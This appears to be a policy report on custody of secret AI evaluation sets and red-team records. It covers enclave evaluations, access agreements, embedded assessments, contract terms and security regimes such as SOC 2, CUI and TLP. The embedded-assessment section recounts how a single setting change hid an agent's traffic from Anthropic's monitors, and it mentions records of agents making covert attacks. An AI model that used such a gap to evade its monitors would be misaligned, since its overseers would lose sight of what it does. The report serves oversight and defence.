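Outside tests of closed frontier models normally rely on contracts and API access. Of the designs that hide the test from the developer, only the enclave has a published trial on a major developer's proprietary model, and that trial took place in 2026.

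Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe an earlier trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used OpenMined's software to run a biology test in an enclave. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released years earlier, and the questions were also public. *Double Blind Evals* adds that there were only five questions. Once everything was in place, the run took less than two hours. Anthropic could see the evaluation code, and according to Bucknall and colleagues the evaluators could see the model's architecture, so each side still learned something about the other's methods. The trial showed that a company and a government body could jointly approve what an enclave would run, but neither had any secrets to protect in this test.

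In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials with real secrets. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses, which left AVERI with sensitive transcripts to protect.

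The trials are an advance, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. An enclave's secrecy is supposed to hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against the user. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Its services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact builds of the operating system. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it or limit it to approved functions. AVERI knew about this problem with the code and went ahead. *Double Blind Evals*, half of whose authors are affiliated with Google, reports these shortcomings. A later trial could reduce the reliance on Google by using another company's cloud and an independent service to verify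 the attestation.

The model was also small enough to run on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 of these GPUs just to hold its weights. NVIDIA says its newer systems can protect up to eight linked GPUs, each with more memory, but the largest models may need several such systems with encrypted connections between them. The Google team lists this as its next step.

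Commercial services may help close the gap. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes a policy stating which versions it has approved, and concludes that running models this way is becoming feasible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) mentions joint work on confidential computing by Microsoft and OpenAI and by Amazon and Anthropic, but still identifies a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Companies are building these services mainly for customers with private data, but an evaluator could use the same technology if the developer agreed to offer its newest models that way before release.

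The other designs are further behind. Hashed answers are ready to use, but only for a narrow range of questions. Escrow with a frontier developer's weights and fully cryptographic evaluation of a frontier model are both still proposals. The special hardware described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) is also still a proposal. It would reveal only the final result to each side and could prove that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training.

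*Double Blind Evals* names legal agreements and code review as the main current bottleneck for enclaves, ahead of computing costs. Both sides would have to finish these and rehearse with a harmless test before a new model arrives, so that only the weights and the questions would be new.

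## How developers, evaluators and governments share access

Until secure hardware can run the largest models, an evaluator usually needs an agreement with the developer to test one. The two decide together who sees the questions, the model and the test records, and who may publish the results.

### What each side wants

Developers want enough detail about failures to fix them. If an evaluator reports only that 12 of 100 attacks got past a model's safeguards, the developer's engineers won't know where to look for the problem. They want the prompts, the model's answers and any ideas the evaluator has about why the attacks worked. But the evaluator wants to try the same attacks on the next model, and the result will mean little if the developer has trained on them. Regulators want to check both the evaluator's test and the developer's repairs, so they need material from each.

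Developers and evaluators clash most sharply over sharing exact prompts, because a developer can block a list of prompts without fixing the weakness behind them. An evaluator can check for this by sharing only part of its record. Suppose it has 100 working attacks of a similar kind. It gives the developer 60, chosen at random, keeps the other 40, and tries all 100 again after the repair. If 57 of the 60 and 37 of the 40 now fail, the developer has probably fixed the weakness. If 57 of the 60 fail but only 20 of the 40, the model has mostly learned to recognise the prompts the developer saw. The drawback is that the 40 attacks still work on the public version while the evaluator withholds them. If they could cause serious harm, the evaluator should share all 100 immediately.

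Developers also have secrets to protect. In their paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and architecture. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Sharing documents also carries a legal risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them. A court could then order the evaluator to hand them over. A developer that fears this will share less, even with an evaluator it trusts.

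The table compares five arrangements. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, and AITE is a testing programme that NIST launched in July 2026.

| Arrangement | Who held the test | Who held the model | Who held the logs | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems | OpenAI, for its own models | Whoever ran the test | Whoever ran the test |
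| AITE | NIST and the organisation that supplied the data | NIST, or the developer if NIST uses an API | NIST | NIST |
| Tests by UK AISI and CAISSI | The institute | The developer | The institute, plus whatever the developer's API keeps | Depends on the agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's tester, who devised attacks on site | Anthropic | Anthropic, for its own systems | METR, after sharing its findings with Anthropic |
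| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI, which had run the tests under investigation | OpenAI | OpenAI, which gave METR transcripts | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of very hard, original problems that Epoch AI gathered from mathematicians and kept unpublished so that models could not train on them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had stopped it from disclosing this earlier. It had not told the mathematicians which company was paying, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

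Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But even a written ban on training would not stop a developer from running several versions of a model on the test and reporting the best score.

Epoch AI's remedy was to hold out a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI did not receive, so that a model's score on them could be compared with its score on the rest. With fewer problems, the comparison can detect only larger advantages. Suppose 50 problems are held out and 250 are not, and a model can really solve 25% of each set. Chance alone could then produce a gap of about 13 percentage points in either direction. The comparison would reveal that a model had memorized most of the solutions, but could easily miss a five-point gain from having seen them.

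ISED argues for holding back a large proportion of a test, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training, but it calls the right amount an open question. It also describes impartial outside bodies, including government institutes, as well suited to keeping such sets, and recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. Under those rules OpenAI could still have paid for FrontierMath, but the mathematicians and the public would have known, and OpenAI would have received a small sample of the problems instead of most of them.

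### NIST's sequestered data

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) puts a government agency, NIST, between the test's author and the developer. NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and receive measurements of how well leading models do it. Model providers submit models and learn how these compare with others on data that none of the models should have been trained on. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment, runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

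The programme is small so far. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public-safety events in images. At launch NIST had results for only one model. It plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, as capacity and interest allow.

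NIST publishes the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. A developer therefore can't hide a bad score, as it could with a private benchmark. But because taking part is voluntary, the rule may put off developers who expect to do badly.

It is less clear how secure the data are. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. Yet its road map lists sufficient security for such data as one of the aims for the finished programme. NIST may mean that it already protects submissions this way but isn't ready to accept other agencies' operational data. Data providers should ask NIST whether this is what it means before sending anything they couldn't replace.

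The protection also depends on where the model runs. If the developer gives NIST the weights, the questions can stay in NIST's closed environment. If NIST uses the developer's API instead, the questions leave that environment with every request, and NIST has to rely on the same promises as any other evaluator.

The three current tests are harmless, so a leak would create some work for NIST and invalidate some scores. The design would suit a hazardous test only if NIST could also limit which of its own staff read the questions.

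### Government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI test models themselves. In August 2024, the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the two institutes had published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In tests like these, the institute normally keeps its questions and transcripts and the developer keeps the model, though the developer's API logs may also contain the questions. The institute can withhold its most sensitive questions, but then it learns less about the model.

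In March 2026, CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI systems whose data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the work will contribute to voluntary standards and best practices. It may eventually reduce the promises CAISSI has to ask of developers.

### How deep the access should go

An evaluator needs more access to some models than to others. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1, which mostly means sending prompts and reading answers, may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. They would use AL2 for a model that is significantly more capable than the last one. AL3, which includes access to weights and full documentation, might suit a much larger jump in capability, or when the decision to release the model depends on the result.

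They treat time and information separately from access to the model. Evaluators have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days before release. With only a few days, an evaluator can't design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong, so it may miss a dangerous capability even if it has deep access. It may also overestimate a capability if it has no time to investigate a surprising result.

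As a result, the most sensitive records that evaluators hold will come from the most capable models. For AL3, the paper's safeguards include escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and rooms on the developer's premises where evaluators can read documents. These safeguards bring evaluators to the material, which limits the number of copies.

### Embedded assessments so far

An embedded assessment takes this idea further. Outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

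David Rein of METR carried out the first one in March 2026, spending three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the vulnerabilities would have been very hard to find from outside. Charnock and colleagues recount that, in one case, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitors. Another fault had left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it.

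The exercise also produced new red-team material, including records of agents making covert attacks and a small test of how well a model can think up attack strategies. This material can help a developer improve its monitors, but it can also help an attacker avoid them. The developer and evaluator should agree beforehand who owns what the evaluator makes on the developer's premises and whether the evaluator may take a copy away.

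METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI in July and August was planned as a two-day visit. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so that the investigators could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR has at least put its reputation behind the claim.

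METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which draws partly on the exercise at Anthropic, came out under different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, but the report does not mark every place where supporting context is missing. OpenAI's investigators explained more clearly how redaction had affected their conclusions, though they had less freedom than METR. A future agreement could combine METR's freedom with a clear explanation of how redaction affected the conclusions.

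Developers have since become more willing to let evaluators in. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with continuing access, desks and company laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised evaluators employee-like access. On October 22 METR reported on another three-week exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This time OpenAI had opened its systems to people looking for weaknesses in general, rather than explaining a past attack.

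### Proposed terms for embedded teams

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, because a developer can change its models, monitors and agents' permissions soon after a short visit ends. They cite the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Evaluators would have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any further request.

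The paper suggests handling information with company-managed devices, activity logs, restrictions on copies outside the building, and rules for storing and deleting notes. These measures protect the developer's material well but the evaluator's much less, because an evaluator who loads a secret test onto a company laptop has put it on a machine the developer controls. The paper warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine its independence, and mentions escrow as one way to hold them. Escrow could also work for secret tests. Alternatively, evaluators could write new tests on site and assume from the start that the developer will see them.

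Under the proposed redaction rules, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The developer could check it for factual errors and request narrow redactions, but the evaluators would decide the final text and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Amodei's version allows redactions of security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material, and of other people's confidential information, but not redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

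Developers could still call many findings "commercially sensitive", since a report of weak safeguards might drive customers away. Evaluators and developers would need a way to settle disputes over the label quickly. The paper suggests publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, which would discourage developers from making weak claims. It also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, so that the public learned only the purpose and dates of the visit. That might persuade a reluctant company to try an assessment once, but as a permanent term it would remove much of the reason to have one. The paper concludes that developers should not be able to block publication.

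Serious findings need to reach senior decision-makers as well as the public. The paper proposes making a named senior employee responsible for responding to them. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in exceptional cases to a government. METR's public report on its first visit to Anthropic describes no such process, though Anthropic did act quickly on some findings. The paper does not specify how serious a finding must be to be escalated, which is the question most likely to cause disagreement in an emergency.

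The government route would involve sending a largely unredacted report, so the receiving agency would first need to be able to store it safely. It should also be possible to report a loss of test material through this route. If an evaluator found that a developer had been training on the evaluator's questions, the team responsible for the training would be the wrong people to decide what to do.

To keep evaluators independent, the paper recommends that they disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer. It also suggests rotating staff and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. METR's free computing credits from OpenAI would at least have to be disclosed, as they were. Rotation would be harder for a small organisation, and it would make custody harder by increasing the number of people who have read the material.

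### What the contract should cover

A custody contract should first state what the recipient may do with the material, because the other terms depend on it. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a template from an earlier NIST testing programme, covers the transfer of software, access credentials and AI-generated data "for research purposes". Including credentials is sensible, since a working login can expose more than a file. But "research" alone would be too broad a purpose for a secret test, because a developer could train on the questions and say it was researching better safeguards.

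A tighter clause would let the developer use the material only to run the agreed test and fix the faults it reveals. The developer could not train on the questions, generate similar ones, use them to choose between versions of a model, or teach a safety filter to recognise them. The FrontierMath case shows why the clause should be in writing, and why no other term should stop the test's maker from naming its funder.

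Evaluation material needs at least two retention periods, a short one for hazardous transcripts and a much longer one for the dated record of each run. The dated record doesn't need to contain any questions or answers, so the evaluator can safely keep it for years.

The clause on subcontractors has to cover individuals and software as well as companies. One of the three investigators at OpenAI worked for Redwood and was on contract to METR, so an agreement that named only METR's employees would not have covered him. Nor would it cover a cloud host, a freelance grader, or an AI service that summarises transcripts. The evaluator should name its subcontractors in advance, bind them to the same terms and remain responsible for what they do. The other party should have a chance to object to any additions.

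The contract should name the people to contact after a breach and set a deadline in hours for the first notice. The custodian shouldn't wait until it has identified the thief to send it. It can report which files may be affected and follow up when it knows more.

Faulty test environments need their own clause. The SC Media column proposes that evaluators have a duty to notify customers, and that customers have a right to make the evaluator check their past runs against any setup later found to be faulty. A notice would list the affected runs, their dates, the control that failed, any activity on outside networks, and the evidence still missing. To avoid trivial notices, the duty to notify would apply only to serious faults in something the customer's runs had used.

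Suppose an evaluator discovers in November that version 4.1 of its harness gave models internet access in May and June. A developer that commissioned 60 runs during the year asks whether its runs were affected. The developer can tell from the records that 18 of them used version 4.1, so instead of doubting all 60, it can focus on those 18 scores and search their transcripts for signs that a model looked up answers or posted questions online.

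In this example the test's author also needs to know, but may have no contract with the developer and may be unaware of the 18 runs. The author should therefore include the same right in the evaluator's licence to use the test. A university department that wrote 100 questions probably can't get answers just by asking, as a large developer often can.

The contract also has to define the exceptions to confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. They also recommend preserving whistleblowers' rights and, where the law allows, having the evaluator warn the developer if a court or agency demands documents from the evaluator. The developer could then ask for confidential treatment before the evaluator hands over the material.

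### What evaluators should publish

Once a test is over, readers need enough information to judge the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report that follows the standard should give the number of questions, how they were marked, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the performance of human experts. It should also state how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether people disagreed about them.

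STREAM also calls for an example question and answer, which could be a problem for a dangerous-capability test. If a detail is hazardous, STREAM would have the developer leave it out of the public report and give it to an independent third party, such as a government institute. The report would include a statement from that third party.

For the imaginary pathogen test, the public might see the number of questions, the scoring method and one harmless example, while an institute would read the rest. The institute should state what it checked, because "two virologists marked all 100 answers and disagreed with three" gives much more assurance than "we have received the details". Such a check would also help correct wrong answers, which tend to persist when a test is secret. The institute would hold another copy that has to be kept secure, but review by even one qualified reader may justify that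 risk.

STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could comply fully while running a poor test, though the detailed report would make the test's flaws easier for readers to notice.

The government institutes have also published advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. It covers existing automatically marked tests but not red-teaming. It notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination, but most of its advice is about running a test well and recording what happened.

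Evaluators often have to adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model, but the document advises against doing this on the questions they will use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 4, 72 and 24. It would send the 72 to the developer's API repeatedly while tuning. Keeping the final questions separate also helps with custody, because the 24 would stay out of the developer's logs until the last run.

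Scoring a model on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a model gets half of 24 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 for all 100. The document acknowledges that a large test may need a smaller share of its questions for tuning. An evaluator with a small, secret test could tune on harmless questions of the same type and save all the sensitive ones for the final run, though settings that work on the harmless questions might not be the best for the sensitive ones.

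The document also tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs and the records of any AI model that marked the answers. These logs make it possible to check a surprising score later, but they also create another copy of the test. Evaluators that try to get past the model's safeguards are told to document their methods and the effects. Those notes form a red-team record, and the document gives no rules for storing it.

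## What existing information-security regimes offer

Evaluators that have to store AI evaluation sets and red-team records can borrow rules from governments, accountants, exam boards and software companies. Each has at least one mechanism for protecting sensitive information that would suit AI tests. Few of their rules would apply to a test automatically, because most take effect only when an agency marks the material or an organisation signs up.

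| Regime | What it protects | Who writes the rules | What brings material under it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Any information the organisation chooses to cover | Two international standards bodies | The organisation's own decision, often at a customer's request | Certification companies |
| SOC 2 | Systems that a company uses to serve its customers | The US accountants' institute | The company hires an auditor | Licensed accountants |
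| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | US government information that is sensitive but not secret | The US National Archives, with security requirements from NIST | A law or government-wide policy, plus a contract for outside holders | The agency, the holder itself or an outside assessor |
| Classified information | US national-security secrets | The president | An authorised official's decision | Agencies and the National Archives' oversight office |
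| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons information | Congress | The subject alone | The Department of Energy |
| Traffic Light Protocol | Warnings and reports that security teams share | An association of incident-response teams | The sender's label | Nobody |
| Coordinated disclosure | Users of faulty software | Researchers, software makers and coordinating bodies | Somebody reports a flaw | The person who reported it |
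| Biological data access | The people whose data researchers study | The funder or database | Somebody deposits the data | An access committee |
| Examination security | Fair scores | The exam board | The board adds a question to its bank | The board's inspectors |
| RAND's security levels | The weights of AI models | RAND, a research organisation | The developer's own decision | Nobody, unless the developer arranges it |

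### Certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that adopts it decides which parts of its work to cover, lists the risks to the information there, and chooses how to treat each risk. It then has to audit itself and correct any problems it finds. ISO/IEC (2022) describe the requirements as generic and suitable for organisations of any type or size. Independent companies, rather than ISO or IEC, issue the certificates, and they normally return every year to check that the organisation still complies.

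This routine would work well for protecting tests. A small evaluator might list "question files on laptops" as a risk, choose disk encryption as the treatment, and later have to show an auditor that every laptop is encrypted. But the evaluator also chooses the scope of the certification. It could have its customer database certified and leave out its biology team, and the certificate would still be valid, so a test author who asks for a certificate should also ask what it covers.

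SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, prepared under professional standards written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, *System and Organization Controls*). In a "type 2" report, management describes its system and claims that its controls were well designed and worked throughout a stated period. The auditor gives an opinion on that claim and lists the tests behind it (Department of Labor, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). This is stronger evidence than a policy document because the auditor has to examine what happened during that period.

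A SOC 2 auditor judges a company's controls partly by the promises the company has made to its customers, so an evaluator that promised little would have an easier audit. Management also chooses much of what the audit covers. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* explains that every report includes security, but confidentiality and "processing integrity" are optional. An organisation that holds a secret test would need both. Processing integrity means that processing is complete, accurate and authorised, and it is the SOC 2 criterion closest to a check for a tampered answer key.

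Management can also leave a subcontractor's controls out of the report, so an evaluator's report might omit the cloud host that stores all its questions. Attackers often get in through suppliers. Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 case in which attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large amounts of those companies' data.

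Some audit reports may be worthless. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes a whistleblower's allegations that Delve, a start-up that sells compliance services, generated fraudulent audit reports and made up evidence for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of this. The AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. Nobody knows how common such fraud is. A developer that relies on an evaluator's SOC 2 report should at least check its dates, scope and auditor, and ask what has changed since.

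SOC 2 reports have restricted readership, so the public can't check their findings. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 rates how dangerous the contents of a particular file are. A certified evaluator could give a model's answer containing dangerous laboratory instructions the same protection as a staff calendar, if its own risk assessment allowed it.

### Official markings

Rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) apply to the information rather than the organisation. NARA's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), the US National Archives and Records Administration's rule for the whole federal government, sets policy for marking, storing, sharing and destroying CUI, and for lifting the controls later. The current text, in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), covers only information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy already requires to be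 protected.

A public registry lists the permitted categories, the marking for each and the law behind it, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. An official therefore can't invent a new label for a document that seems sensitive. The registry would be worth copying because, if every custodian used the same short list of grades, an evaluator in one country would know how to store a file from another without interpreting words like "sensitive" or "restricted".

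Information can also be CUI only if the US government creates or possesses it, or someone else does so for the government or on its behalf, according to the rule's definition as reproduced by CustomsMobile. A test that a university writes for its own research doesn't qualify, however dangerous it is. If the university submits the test to NIST's AITE programme, NIST's copy may become CUI, but the university's copy normally remains outside the rule.

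Outside organisations that hold CUI usually have to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for systems that the government doesn't run. The list is binding only through a contract or other agreement. According to Petronella Tech's *What Is CUI?*, a security vendor's guide, a standard defence contract clause requires suppliers to implement SP 800-171, and the second level of a Defense Department certification programme corresponds to the same requirements. Depending on the contract, the supplier assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor. The clause also gives suppliers 72 hours to report a cyber incident, a kind of deadline that the RUSI taskforce left to be set in contracts.

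SP 800-171 is concrete enough for an evaluator to work through. Its requirements include access control, logging, staff screening and the destruction of storage media. They are designed to protect confidentiality, and although some would also make tampering harder, an organisation could meet them all without checking whether its answer key was still correct. A custody standard based on SP 800-171 would need to add cryptographic hashes of the files and a second copy of the answers for comparison.

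Classified information has stricter rules. Under the executive order that governs it, an authorised official who decides that disclosure could damage national security classifies the information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how serious the damage would be. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. To read classified information, a person must have a clearance, sign a secrecy agreement and need to know the particular information.

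The separation of clearance from need to know would transfer well to AI evaluations. A clearance shows that the government trusts someone in general, while need to know depends on the task. A cleared virologist checking questions about influenza doesn't need to open the ones about smallpox. Small evaluators often ignore need to know and give a trusted hire access to everything.

Restricted Data is a separate category for information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Act makes this information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if no official has marked it and the person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the US government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author said he had pieced together from public sources. The government dropped the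 case after other publications printed similar material.

This is the only regime in the table that could impose secrecy on a professor's private notes purely because of their subject. It covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a virology test. Extending it to biology would be hard because information about how a virus spreads may be as useful to someone developing a vaccine as to someone planning an attack, whereas the physics of a bomb has few civilian uses.

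### Limits set by the sender

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) allows people to share sensitive information without a law or an official marking. The sender labels a message, and the label tells recipients how far they may pass it on. FIRST (2022), the association that maintains the protocol, recognises four labels:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER is for people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients.
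- TLP:GREEN is for the wider professional community, but not for public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR has no limits.

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* makes the sender responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the label. A recipient who wants to share information more widely than the label allows needs the sender's explicit permission, and the sender can add further restrictions. The protocol is popular partly because it is simple. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adopted the current version in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

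The Traffic Light Protocol's TLP:AMBER marking lets recipients share information with their clients on a need-to-know basis. A third-party AI evaluator's clients are often the developers whose models it tests. If a university sent such an evaluator a held-out set marked TLP:AMBER, the evaluator might think it could share the questions with a developer. The stricter TLP:AMBER+STRICT marking keeps the information within the recipient's organisation. Test authors should use this marking or name the permitted readers.

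The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) works because security teams exchange warnings constantly, and a team that ignores the labels may stop receiving them. An AI developer that sees a secret test once a year has less to lose. The labels don't encrypt anything, and ignoring them carries no penalty unless a contract adds one. INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the protocol as being for sensitive but unclassified information. HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years* quotes FIRST's statement that the labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public university that receives a request for its test questions will need a legal exemption to refuse.

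Coordinated disclosure also depends mostly on custom. A researcher who finds a flaw in software reports it privately to the maker and agrees to stay silent for a fixed period while the maker fixes it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws, made a 90-day deadline well known. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that passes reports between researchers and companies, has long used 45 days. After the deadline, the researcher can publish even if the maker has done nothing, which prevents the maker from suppressing the report. If attackers are already using the flaw, the period may be only days.

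An evaluator could use the same 90-day deadline for red-team findings. It would give the developer the working attack on day 1 and, on day 90, publish the type of weakness and whether the developer had fixed it. This would work better than an open-ended confidentiality agreement, under which the developer could delay for years.

The final step in software disclosure, publishing the technical details, would often be wrong for AI. A software maker can usually fix the faulty code, and after that the details are useful mainly to defenders. But a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on other companies' models, and a hazardous answer in a red-team transcript stays hazardous after the model is updated.

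In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) proposed that developers send their red-team results, with detailed records of their fixes, to a central body that could compare models. She based the proposal on a US executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A central body could notice that the same attack worked on several companies' models, which no single developer would see. It would also hold working attacks on all of those models, so it would need better security than any company reporting to it.

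### Access committees and exam boards

Biologists already share sensitive data through access committees. The best-known example is dbGaP, a US National Institutes of Health database that holds genetic and health data from research volunteers. To get access, a scientist describes the planned research, and their institution agrees to the conditions. A committee then checks whether the proposed use fits what the volunteers consented to. Approval covers a specific project for a limited time.

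Review by an access committee requires more of the applicant than the online form for WMDP's hazardous biology papers, and it makes someone clearly responsible for refusing requests. A committee for a virology test could ask what the applicant wants to measure, why a public test wouldn't do, where the files will be kept, and when the applicant will delete them. It could then release 50 questions instead of 200 if 50 were enough.

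The committees at dbGaP protect volunteers' privacy. They have no particular reason to ask whether a dataset could help someone make a virus more dangerous, and a test that contains no volunteers' data might never come before them. A committee for hazardous tests would need members who understood both the biology and the security risks. It would also need to meet at short notice, because an evaluator with four days' access to a model can't wait for a monthly meeting.

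Since January 2025, NIH has also expected users of its controlled data to follow NIST SP 800-171, and since April 2025 it has barred institutions in several countries, including China and Russia, from access. A committee can therefore decide who gets the data while using another body's security rules. A new custody committee that did the same would have much less to draft.

Exam boards have the most relevant experience, because their material also consists of questions and answers that lose their value when candidates see them early. In the UK, schools must keep question papers in secure storage, and a second person must check that a packet is the right one before anyone opens it. Inspectors visit schools without warning to review these arrangements. The custodian of an AI evaluation set could easily require the same second-person check when someone loads a test into a harness, where opening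 the wrong file might send secret questions through the wrong API.

Exam boards also plan for leaks by rotating questions. Suppose a custodian has a bank of 200 questions and picks 50 at random for each round of testing. Two rounds will share 12.5 questions on average (50 × 50 ÷ 200), so if the whole first round leaks, about a quarter of the second will have leaked too. A model that gets 40% of unseen questions and 95% of leaked ones right would then score about 14 percentage points higher in the second round than it would have without the leak. If the custodian instead divides the bank into four separate sets of 50, a leak in one round won't affect the next, but the bank will run out after four rounds.

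Testing companies learned how quickly people can copy a question bank. In 1994 Kaplan, which coaches students for exams, sent employees to take the computer version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US test for graduate-school applicants, and write down the questions they remembered. They recalled enough to show that the bank was too small for a test given on many different days. Human experts who take an AI test to set a baseline could copy its questions in the same way. If each expert sees a different 50 of the test's 200 questions, no one expert can remember them all.

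A new set of questions may be harder than the old one, so exam boards usually repeat a few questions to link the scores. AI evaluators can link scores more easily by running last year's model on the new questions, as long as the developer still offers that model.

Rotation protects only the score, however, and does nothing about hazardous knowledge that has already leaked.

### Levels matched to attackers

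All these regimes leave open how strong the protection has to be. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) addresses that question for weights. It defines five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and lists 38 ways to steal weights. Experts estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each safeguard to the lowest level at which the attack it stops becomes feasible, and adjusted the results after further discussion with experts.

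| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Encryption keys in a managed system, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | SP 800-171 or equivalent, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
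| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to Top Secret, eight layers |

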